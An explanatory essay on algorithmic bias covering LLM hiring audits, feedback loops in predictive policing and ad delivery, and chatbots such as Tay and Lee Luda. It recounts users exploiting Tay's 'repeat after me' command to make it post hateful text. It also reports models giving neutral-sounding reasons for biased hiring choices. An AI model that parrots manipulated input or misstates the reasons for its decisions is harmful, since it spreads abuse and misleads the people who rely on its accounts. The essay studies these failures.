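Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models in this way. They used about 6,000 real American job adverts and asked each model whether it would interview a candidate, "yes" or "no". To test for racial bias, they gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women.

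Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names over White names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Other audits have also found advantages for women, but their findings on race are less consistent. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *AI in hiring*, the researchers' VoxDev summary of an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs, reports that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. The detailed paper on that experiment, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that women scored higher both in jobs where women are common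 and in jobs where they are rare. A model that simply copied the make-up of each occupation would not produce this pattern.

Small changes to the test can produce much larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts still told models not to discriminate.

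They also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Some CVs mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models again treated the two groups differently, so the college acted as a proxy for race.

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks located the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the models read the CVs. The gaps usually fell below 1 per cent and never exceeded 2.5 per cent. This is strong evidence that the models were using information about race and sex, but it does not show which part of their training taught them to.

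Two audits from late 2026 point the other way. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the average difference was $899.

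The versions differed in more than name and sex, however. The men's CVs used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to reflect how people often describe men and women. In a smaller test on 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues kept these words the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models then gave the male version a significantly higher estimate in the recruiter's role, but only one of four did in the expert's. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

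*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of the job advert. Across six models that anyone can download, assertive language lowered the scores of female candidates, and warmer, more cooperative language partly reversed this. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way, the effect was 0.31 for assertive language on women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for coded language on non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's race or sex, which real CVs seldom contain.

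The researchers asked different questions, so these results conflict less than they seem to. For example, a model could recommend more women for interview and still suggest paying them less. But the results do rule out any simple claim that language models favour men, women or White candidates. In an older University of Washington study, three models that ranked CVs favoured White-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names only 11 per cent of the time. Keita and colleagues note that these were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them.

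A finding of no bias can mislead too. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. A system that gives nearly every applicant the same score treats all groups equally but is useless for choosing staff.

The results that favour Black and female candidates fit poorly with the claim that AI systems reproduce human discrimination, since experiments on human employers have repeatedly found discrimination against Black applicants. Gaebler and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they suspect the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct biases. Gao and colleagues think the change between 2023 and 2024 is consistent with this. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they compared different models and had only one from 2023. If this suspicion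 is right, human-written text explains only part of today's bias, and some of it came from developers' attempts to remove an earlier bias.

### Are human recruiters any better?

Human recruiters discriminate too, which is an obvious objection to Mann and O'Neil's argument. Yarger and colleagues cite an analysis of 28 American field experiments, in which White applicants received on average 36 per cent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants and 24 per cent more than Latino ones. The gap for Black applicants had not changed since 1989. Keita and colleagues report that in a later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to large companies, typically Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues found almost exactly the same gap in GPT-3.5, although they compare their result with a figure of 1.6 points, which adjusts for employer and occupation.

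Biased software can still be an improvement. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared algorithms with recruiters using 88,666 applications to a large American firm. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants and 9.4 per cent of those the recruiters chose to interview. But a conventional model, trained to predict who would be hired if interviewed, would have cut their share further, to 4.2 per cent.

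Li and colleagues also tried an exploring model, which gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were most uncertain, because the firm would learn most from interviewing them. It would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees to 24.3 per cent. Both models would have selected more women for interview than the recruiters did. The researchers estimate that the firm would have hired 32 per cent of the conventional model's choices and 27 per cent of the exploring model's, compared with 10 per cent of the recruiters'. The same hiring history could therefore lead to much less racial diversity among interviewees or much more, depending on how the developers designed the model.

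Even a conventional model can sometimes correct the biases of the recruiters it learns from. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that this depends on how inconsistent the recruiters were. Suppose they usually reject graduates of little-known colleges, but occasionally interview one because they are in a good mood. If those few interview well, a model that predicts interview success can learn that the recruiters were wrong about such graduates. If the recruiters had rejected every such graduate, the records would contain no evidence that they were wrong. With too little inconsistency, the model codifies the bias or makes it worse.

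Cowgill tested this at a company hiring software engineers, where an algorithm overrode human screeners' decisions at random. Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14 per cent more likely to pass a face-to-face interview and receive an offer than those chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. The interviewers did not know who had selected each candidate. The algorithm also led the company to hire more non-traditional candidates, including women, members of racial minorities and people without a referral. The study covers only one company, but it is direct evidence that a model trained on biased decisions need not repeat them.

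Kleinberg and colleagues add that discrimination by an algorithm should be easier to prove than discrimination by a person. Recruiters can lie about their reasons, or may not know them. An investigator can examine an algorithm's training data, find out which outcome it predicts, and change one detail of an application to see whether the score changes. The audits of language models could test the same CV under twelve names, whereas a human recruiter would notice the repetition.

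But Kleinberg and colleagues say this advantage depends on rules obliging companies to store the training data and other components and make them available. Without such safeguards, they say, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objects that hiring software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot verify vendors' claims to have tested it for bias. People who never get an interview also struggle to identify what led to their rejection, so they rarely sue. However, a case against the software company Workday is now going ahead.

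Investigators with access to a hiring system can still be misled by its explanations or its weights. When Karvonen and Marks asked models to explain their decisions, the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased choices, much as a person might. A simpler model's weights can mislead because, as Cowgill points out, an algorithm that penalises inexperience may still help inexperienced candidates if the recruiters it replaces penalised them more. To find out whether software has made hiring fairer, investigators have to compare its decisions with those the recruiters would have made.

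Keeping a human in charge of the final decision may not help much either. In another experiment, at the University of Washington, 528 people choosing between candidates showed little bias when they worked alone, but when a simulated AI system gave them recommendations, they mirrored its bias.

### Records and live use

The systems at St George's and Amazon learned from records, as did the language models. The St George's system learned from the behaviour of selectors in the 1970s. Amazon's learned from that of past applicants and perhaps recruiters, and the people whose behaviour the language models learned from include millions whose writing had nothing to do with hiring. None of the systems learned from live interaction, since they were already finished when they scored applicants and did not learn from those applications.

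Some hiring tools blur this distinction. Rieke and Bogen mention models that adapt over time to their users' preferences. A recruiter who kept skipping women's CVs could unintentionally teach such a tool to rank women lower.

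## Feedback loops in policing and online advertising

A model trained on biased decisions can learn their bias once and then stay the same. The program at St George's copied the selection panel's habits, but its rejections did not change the records that Franglen had built it from. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect the data it learns from next. An early error can then last indefinitely, or grow, without further input from the people who first made it.

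### What counts as a loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of a feedback loop from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A loop exists only if a system's decision affects something the system later uses, so regular retraining alone does not create one. A weather service may update its model every night with the day's rainfall, but there is no loop because the forecast doesn't affect the rainfall recorded. A bank that retrains its model on repayments does have a loop, because its lending decisions determine whose repayments it can observe.

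The bank sees outcomes only for the people it lends to, so some of its mistakes last longer than others. If it overestimates how reliable a group of borrowers is, it lends to them, sees them default and corrects itself. If it underestimates them, it turns them away and never sees the repayments that would show its mistake. This differs from label bias because every record the bank holds may be accurate. Li and colleagues designed their exploring model to address the same problem in hiring.

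A decision can also change who uses a system, or the outcome the system predicts. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that understands native speakers better than other people. If the others stop using it, its new training data will come mostly from native speakers, and it may get even worse at understanding anyone else. A lender that charges a supposedly risky customer more interest makes a default more likely, which helps its prediction come true. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can make bias worse, but can also preserve or reduce it.

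### The Oakland simulation

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, a leading program of the 2010s, divided a city into small boxes and gave each a risk score. As Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, explains, the method came from research on earthquakes, in which one tremor makes others nearby more likely for a while. The score for a box at time *t* is

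μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate of crime. Only crimes that the police recorded raise the rate above μ. Each one, at time tᵢ, adds a boost of size θω, which fades at the rate ω. If ω were 0.1 per day, a boost would halve in about a week.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied this formula to the Oakland police's records of drug crime. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census data. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. The software would have sent officers back to much the same places. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

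This disparity came from the police records the software used, not from a feedback loop. As an article for the American Mathematical Society points out, it appears even on the assumption that extra patrols lead to no extra arrests.

To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran the simulation again with a 20 per cent chance each day that officers would discover additional crime in a targeted box. They added these discoveries to the records used for the next predictions. The predicted odds of crime in the targeted boxes then rose compared with the rest of the city, although underlying drug use had not changed.

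In *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol told the news site Mic that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Isaac replies that the company's lobbyist, in emails to the San Francisco police, had listed drug crime among the crimes it predicted. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime for their simulation because health surveys measure it independently of the police. The Markup (2021) notes that they fed Oakland's data into the published algorithm rather than using predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Their simulation is therefore evidence about the method, not about what happened in any city.

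Another objection is that people don't always take drugs at home, so the map of drug users may be wrong. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. Their better point is that the loop doesn't depend on the map. Even if the records had represented crime fairly at the start, patrols that followed the predictions would have made them unrepresentative.

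### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove this with a much simpler model. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one each day. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer will go to A.

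Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with three red balls and one black. The next ball added is red with probability 3/4, which raises the share of red to 4/5, or black with probability 1/4, which lowers it to 3/5. On average, the new share is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as before. This is true for any mixture of balls, so the share does not tend to move towards the correct value of one half.

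A's share of patrols eventually settles, but at a random value, so the officer could patrol for ever without learning that the areas are the same. That value follows a beta distribution, whose shape here depends only on how many red and black balls the urn held at the start. With one of each, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With three red and one black, A ends up with more than half of the patrols seven times out of eight. With 60 red and 40 black, A's share usually ends up between 50 and 70 per cent. The outcome is largely luck when the starting record is short, but keeps most of the record's initial bias when it is long.

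With equal crime rates, the loop preserves the initial bias on average but does not increase it. A small real difference between the areas is enough to change this. Suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time, and a visit to B 11 per cent. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be giving each area the same share of patrols as it has of crime, which for B is 11/21, or 52.4 per cent. If B's current share of patrols is *x*, its average share of the newly recorded crimes is

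11*x* / (11*x* + 10(1 − *x*))

When *x* is 50 per cent, the formula gives the correct answer, 52.4 per cent. But once the new records raise *x* to 52.4 per cent, the formula gives 54.8 per cent, and when *x* is 90 per cent, it gives 90.8 per cent. B's share of the new records is always larger than its share of the old ones, so *x* keeps rising until all the patrols go to B. B's higher crime rate affects the records twice, because officers find more crime there on each visit and also visit more often.

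The proof is about the very long run, however, and rates this close make the shift slow. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and random variation averaged out, B's share would take about 37 years of daily visits to reach 60 per cent, because each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills up. The shift would be faster in PredPol's version, which used only a limited period of records and gave recent crimes more weight. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day.

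They then ran the model with figures from Oakland. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and another area, which they picked at random, had 7. By the health-survey estimate, the first had only about 1.6 times as much drug use as the second, so it should have received 61 per cent of the patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

### Residents' reports and a correction

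Police also record crimes that residents report. These reports weaken the feedback loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer is, so crimes in a neglected area can still enter the data.

Crime reports don't remove the loop, because the area with more patrols still gets more discoveries on top of its reports. If the crime rates are 10 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, and reports and discoveries each count for half, B should get 75 per cent of the patrols. With that share, over 100 days, reports add 5 to A's record and 15 to B's. The officer's 25 visits to A add 1.25, and the 75 visits to B add 11.25. B now has 26.25 of the 32.5 new entries, or 81 per cent, so its share of patrols rises above the correct level. It stops rising at 82 per cent, where B's share of new entries equals its share of patrols.

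The table gives B's long-run share of patrols for different crime rates, calculated from the formulas of Ensign and colleagues.

| Crime rate in A and B | Correct share for B | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | Random, depending on the starting record | 50% |
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 30% | 75% | 100% | 82.3% |

Residents' reports make a large difference here, but the model wrongly assumes that people report crime at its true rate in every area. Isaac cites an American study covering 1973 to 2005, in which victims reported only 40 per cent of non-lethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes, and non-white victims were less likely to report. Police behaviour can also change how much people report. Another study that Isaac cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency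 calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Software that uses residents' reports could therefore underestimate crime in neighbourhoods that distrust the police.

Ensign and colleagues' correction changes only the data that go into the model. They draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and add the crime to the record only if that ball has the other area's colour. Suppose that 90 per cent of patrols go to A, and that the crime rates are again 10 and 11 per cent. In 1,000 days the officer makes 900 visits to A and finds 90 crimes, of which the rule keeps a tenth, or 9. The 100 visits to B turn up 11 crimes, of which the rule keeps nine tenths, or 9.9. The new entries are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the crime rates, even though A received nine times as many visits.

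In this example the rule throws away more than four fifths of the discoveries. A department could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey researchers do when they have interviewed too many people from one group. Both methods require every area to have some chance of a visit, because officers make no discoveries in a neighbourhood they never go to.

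Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's formula by simulating a year 300 times. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct value. Adding it made the share vary around the correct value, though still by a good deal. They warn that the correction may fail if reports and discoveries do not follow true crime rates.

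### Evidence from real patrols

The urn model leaves out the main purpose of a patrol, which is to prevent crime. If officers deter burglars, the area they visit will have fewer burglaries on record, its score will fall and the software will send them elsewhere, so the loop corrects itself. Only evidence from real patrols can settle which of these effects is stronger.

The best evidence on this comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a study of a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes its predictions were based on, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to anyone, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones they never saw.

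In the boxes on the maps, serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30 per cent. Calls about gunshots increased, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call when police were near. Both kinds of record were used in later predictions, so the same patrols lowered a box's score through the crime records and raised it through the gunshot calls. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a department includes. However, she had no data on where officers went and did not follow the scores over time to see which effect was larger.

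Across the boxes and those surrounding them, patrols also reduced arrests of White people for serious violent crime, but not arrests of Black people. Within the boxes alone, Black people made up a disproportionate share of the additional arrests in traffic incidents. This jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents to make predictions, but a department that did would risk creating the kind of loop that Lum and Isaac described, because officers have a lot of discretion over whom they stop.

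The only randomised evidence on race and arrests comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes marked by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The method was chosen at random, and officers did not know which had been used. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two methods. Arrests and crime inside the boxes both roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, and arrests per crime were no higher.

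Isaac, who helped write the Oakland study, disputes the conclusion of Brantingham and Mohler, who had helped found PredPol, and neither side's analysis is conclusive. When Isaac adjusted the figures for the size of each group, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose significantly on days when the algorithm was used. But Isaac's tests appear to use arrests per 100,000 residents instead of the number of arrests, which can make a handful of arrests in a small population look like strong evidence.

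The trial could not have detected much of a feedback loop. It compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same biases, and both worked in the same divisions on alternating days, so any distortion in the records could affect both. The predictions also used burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. They did not use arrests for minor offences such as loitering and drug possession, which according to Isaac made up more than a third of arrests in each division. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a department bases its predictions on arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

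Police can create a feedback loop without sophisticated software by sending officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared this older practice, called hot spots policing, with PredPol's method, using crime records from Baltimore. The researchers simulated 300 days under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any of it. Both approaches developed feedback loops. PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven of the eight cases and divided patrols most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five, but the researchers warn that its bias could worsen over a longer period.

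In some of the Baltimore simulations, the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. A feedback loop can amplify any imbalance in the crime records, whichever neighbourhoods are over-represented. In Oakland, the imbalance came from years of uneven drug enforcement.

### Learning from clicks

Online advertising has a faster loop, because a platform can observe thousands of reactions in an hour. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) describes how Google's AdSense program placed adverts on other companies' websites. Advertisers supplied the searches they wanted to target, one or more possible texts and the price they would pay for a click. They paid only when someone clicked, so Google had a financial reason to show whichever text attracted the most clicks.

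Suppose a company that sells public records supplies two ad texts to appear when somebody searches for a person's name. One is neutral, and 2.0 per cent of viewers click on it. In the other, the company asks whether the person has been arrested, and 2.4 per cent click. After showing each text 50,000 times, the platform has about 1,000 clicks on the neutral text and 1,200 on the other, a difference too large to be due to chance. If the platform favours the text with the higher click rate, it will soon show the arrest version almost every time, even though only four more viewers in every thousand clicked on it.

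If the arrest text gets slightly more clicks with names common among Black people, and the neutral text with names common among White people, the platform will divide the adverts almost completely by race. More than 97 per cent of viewers would have ignored either text, so the pattern would be very poor evidence of what most viewers thought.

In the urn model, the officer gets the crime rates wrong. The advertising platform may correctly identify which text gets more clicks, but it exaggerates the difference by giving that text nearly all the views. It can also pick the wrong text. If the neutral text happens to get few clicks in its first few hundred showings and the platform drops it, the platform will collect no more clicks that could show the mistake.

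### Adverts that suggest an arrest

Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a search for her own name produced an advert beginning "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". It came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. She paid for its report, which contained no arrest record for her.

To find out whether this was a pattern, she collected 2,184 full names of real people, with first names that American parents had given mostly to Black babies or mostly to White babies. She searched for them on two websites that carried Google's adverts. Searches for names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine produced adverts suggesting an arrest 81 to 86 per cent of the time on one site and 92 to 95 per cent of the time on the other. For Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the figures were 23 to 29 per cent and 0 to 60 per cent.

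These names are among the most striking examples. Across all the names, on the site with more adverts, a Black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely than a White-identifying name to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest. One exception was Dustin, a name given mostly to White babies, which brought up such adverts in 81 per cent of searches on one site and in every search on the other.

Searches for Jill Foley, Jill Schneider and Jill James brought up neutral adverts from Instant Checkmate, although the company's database had arrest records under all three names. The wording of the adverts therefore did not simply depend on whether the database had an arrest record for the name.

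Sweeney did not establish what caused the difference. Instant Checkmate could have chosen harsher texts for names that sounded Black. The company denied this, saying that it had given Google the same texts for groups of surnames, whatever the first name. If so, Google's system may have learned from people who clicked more often on the arrest text when the first name sounded Black. But surnames also differ between racial groups, so assigning texts by surname could have caused some of the gap on its own. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing different first names with the same surname, and could test the click explanation directly with Google's click records.

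The study is therefore strong evidence that adverts differed by race, but only suggestive evidence that a system learned this difference from users. The claim that it learned from clicks depends on how the business worked and on the company's own account of what it had supplied.

### When some viewers cost more

An advert can also reach an uneven audience without any difference in clicks. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), studied an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. More men saw it, although women who saw it were no less likely to click. This happened because many advertisers bid against one another to reach young women, which raises the price of showing them any advert.

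Suppose it costs 1p to show an advert to a man and 1.5p to show it to a woman. A budget of £100 then buys 10,000 views by men or about 6,700 by women. A platform that tries to get the most views for the money will show the advert to men for as long as it can find them. The human behaviour behind this gap is bidding by other companies, which may be selling cosmetics or holidays, so the gap can arise even if nobody involved believes that science is for men.

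Price and predicted interest can also combine to skew who sees an advert. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that Facebook delivered adverts to skewed audiences even when the advertiser had asked for an inclusive one. The advertiser's budget and the content of the advert both contributed significantly. The study attributes the skew partly to competition in the advertising market and partly to Facebook's predictions about which groups would find an advert relevant. An employer could therefore aim a job advert at everyone and still reach mostly one sex, without intending or knowing it.

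Regulators have begun to hold platforms responsible for this. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not legally binding, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. Under such a ruling, a platform can be responsible for who saw the adverts, whether the result came from clicks, prices or something else.

### Testing a system that shapes its own data

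A feedback loop makes it harder to tell whether a behaviour goes away when the human input changes, because the system controls part of that input. If viewers lost interest in adverts about arrests, a platform that showed only those adverts would have no data showing that they now preferred the neutral text. In policing, patrols would still go to areas chosen from the old records even if officers began recording all their findings fairly.

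One can test for a feedback loop by temporarily overriding some of the system's choices. A platform can show both ad texts equally often to a small random group of viewers, and a police department can send some patrols to map boxes chosen at random. If the gap in clicks or recorded crime then shrinks in the new data, the system's earlier choices were helping to maintain it. A gap that remains has another cause, such as what viewers choose to click on or which crimes residents report.

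Interrupting the loop can also help repair the system. PredPol's designers suggested using 365 days of records, so a year of evenly spread patrols would replace all the old discoveries with more representative ones. The drawback is that police would ignore the predictions for that year, including any that were right. An advertising platform loses much less by showing a few thousand people an advert they are slightly less likely to click on.

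## Chatbots that copied their users

Chatbots should offer the clearest cases of learning through interaction in the narrow sense, because people talk to them directly and developers designed some of them to learn from the conversation, though a chatbot can also repeat a user's insult without having learned it.

If a user writes "cats are awful" and a chatbot then says the same, it may be parroting, which means that a command makes it repeat whatever the user types next. It may instead be influenced by the user's earlier messages, which are still in its context. Or it may have learned the words, by storing them or adjusting its weights to fit them, in which case it could give a different user the same reply a week later.

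A simple program shows how stored learning can go wrong. Smerity's *TayAndYou* describes Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted to online discussion groups in 1984. It picked each word according to how often that word had followed the previous ones in its source text. A similar program might also count its users' messages. If "lovely" has followed "cats are" six times and "awful" has followed it twice, the program continues with "awful" 25 per cent of the time. One user then types "cats are awful" twelve times. The count for "awful" rises to 14 out of 20, so everyone who mentions cats has a 70 per cent chance of getting that answer. If the program counted repeated messages from the same user only once, the chance would be 3 in 9, or 33 per cent.

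### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft said on Tay's website, quoted in Snopes (2016), that it had built the chatbot from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. It also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

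Microsoft was vague about what this meant. Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016) reports that Tay made a simple profile of each user, with details such as a nickname and favourite food, and matched its language to theirs. Microsoft also kept conversations for up to a year to improve the service. A profile would affect Tay's replies to that user but would not teach it to insult anyone else.

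Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets within about 16 hours. Some praised Hitler, and one wished that feminists would "burn in hell". Microsoft took Tay offline.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the events in a post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the message board 4chan began baiting Tay at about 11 in the morning but had little success for several hours. At about 4.50 in the afternoon, someone discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions were on 4chan. Thomas at first wrote that Tay also absorbed the dictated text and reused it later, but he withdrew this claim the same day after finding no evidence for it.

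Davi Ottenheimer, whose Twitter posts had alerted Thomas to the command, argues in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay wasn't learning at all. Ottenheimer looked through tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictation. Users then posted screenshots that left out the command, so Tay seemed to be speaking for itself. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, but The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and reported in *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

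Microsoft's explanation changed. At first it said Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", which suggested users had taught it. A spokesperson then blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March the company apologised and took full responsibility, admitting "a critical oversight for this specific attack", as CNNMoney reports. It did not identify the flaw, or say whether anything users wrote had entered Tay's weights or a store of phrases that Tay could reuse with other people.

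### Replies that nobody dictated

Some of Tay's offensive replies came without the command. In the most famous case, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats this reply as proof that Tay had internalised language from trolls, people who provoke others for fun.

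The reply shows only that nobody dictated it. Thomas thought it looked like an ordinary machine-made sentence, in which the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism after processing a large body of text, then applied them to the wrong person. Smerity found that one of Tay's wittier replies duplicated a tweet posted a month earlier, before Tay's release, and suspected that many of the offensive replies were also near-copies of old tweets. If so, the prejudice was in Tay's original training data, and the program may not have learned from its users at all. One matching tweet is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it shows that at least one striking reply did not come from live learning.

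The Verge also found that Tay contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism, and it both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, without having been told to repeat either remark. A program that drew on public arguments about these subjects would contradict itself whether or not it was still learning. Users probably steered other replies through context, since CNNMoney mentions that they found ways to trick Tay into agreeing with hateful statements.

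Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay's design incorporated users' text into its replies and tweets. Hammond doubted that recording strings of words and reassembling them should be called "learning". But the imaginary program that counts remarks about cats is no more sophisticated, and it could still pass one user's insult on to everyone else.

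Tay is therefore good evidence of parroting but weak evidence of learning. It probably retained some of what it learned from users, because Microsoft designed it to adapt to them. To show that this learning caused the offensive replies, someone would have to find an insult that was missing from the original data, arrived in one user's message and later appeared in a reply to a different user who had not prompted it. Microsoft had the records to check this but published no such analysis. XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot with 40 million users in China, behaved well, which suggests that hostile users were part of Tay's problem. This doesn't show whether Tay learned from them, because parroting depends on hostile users just as much as learning does.

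A much smaller chatbot provides a clearer example, though only an anecdotal one. Thomas quotes a developer whose program became "casually racist" a day or two after its launch. Using the logs, the developer traced this to a single abusive user. After several months of conversation with other people, the program made racist remarks less often but had not stopped.

### Lee Luda's borrowed replies

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users within a month of its release. In January 2021 users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. South Korea's privacy regulator investigated the chatbot's developer, ScatterLab. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings.

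ScatterLab had trained the chatbot's model on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app. The company had obtained the messages through two of its other apps. It also built a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties, and programmed the chatbot to answer by selecting a message from it. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900), partly because users of the other apps had not explicitly consented to this use of their messages.

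Lee Luda's replies were sentences that real women had written to other people about other things. Someone might have written "I can't stand them" about a pair of shoes. If the chatbot selected that message when a user asked about an ethnic minority, the reply would be racist even though the original message wasn't. Other messages may have been prejudiced when they were written. The regulator's case was about privacy, so its findings don't show how many of the offensive replies came from each kind of message.

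This was learning in the broad sense, because the messages came from private conversations between people rather than with the chatbot. The behaviour was stored in both the model's weights and the database. ScatterLab could have stopped a particular reply by deleting one message, but the model might then have selected another like it.

### BlenderBot 3: learning from users in batches

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 and said that it would learn from them. Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that the chatbot had displayed antisemitic stereotypes and claimed that Donald Trump was still president.

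Conversations with users did not immediately change BlenderBot 3's weights, so users could not have taught it these things that way. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the model was "not updated online". Meta would collect conversations first and retrain the model on large batches of them later. The early replies must have come from its original training text (which included Reddit discussions), web pages it found while answering, or what users had written to it. The bot could also save short notes about a conversation, such as "I have a black cat", and put them back into its context later.

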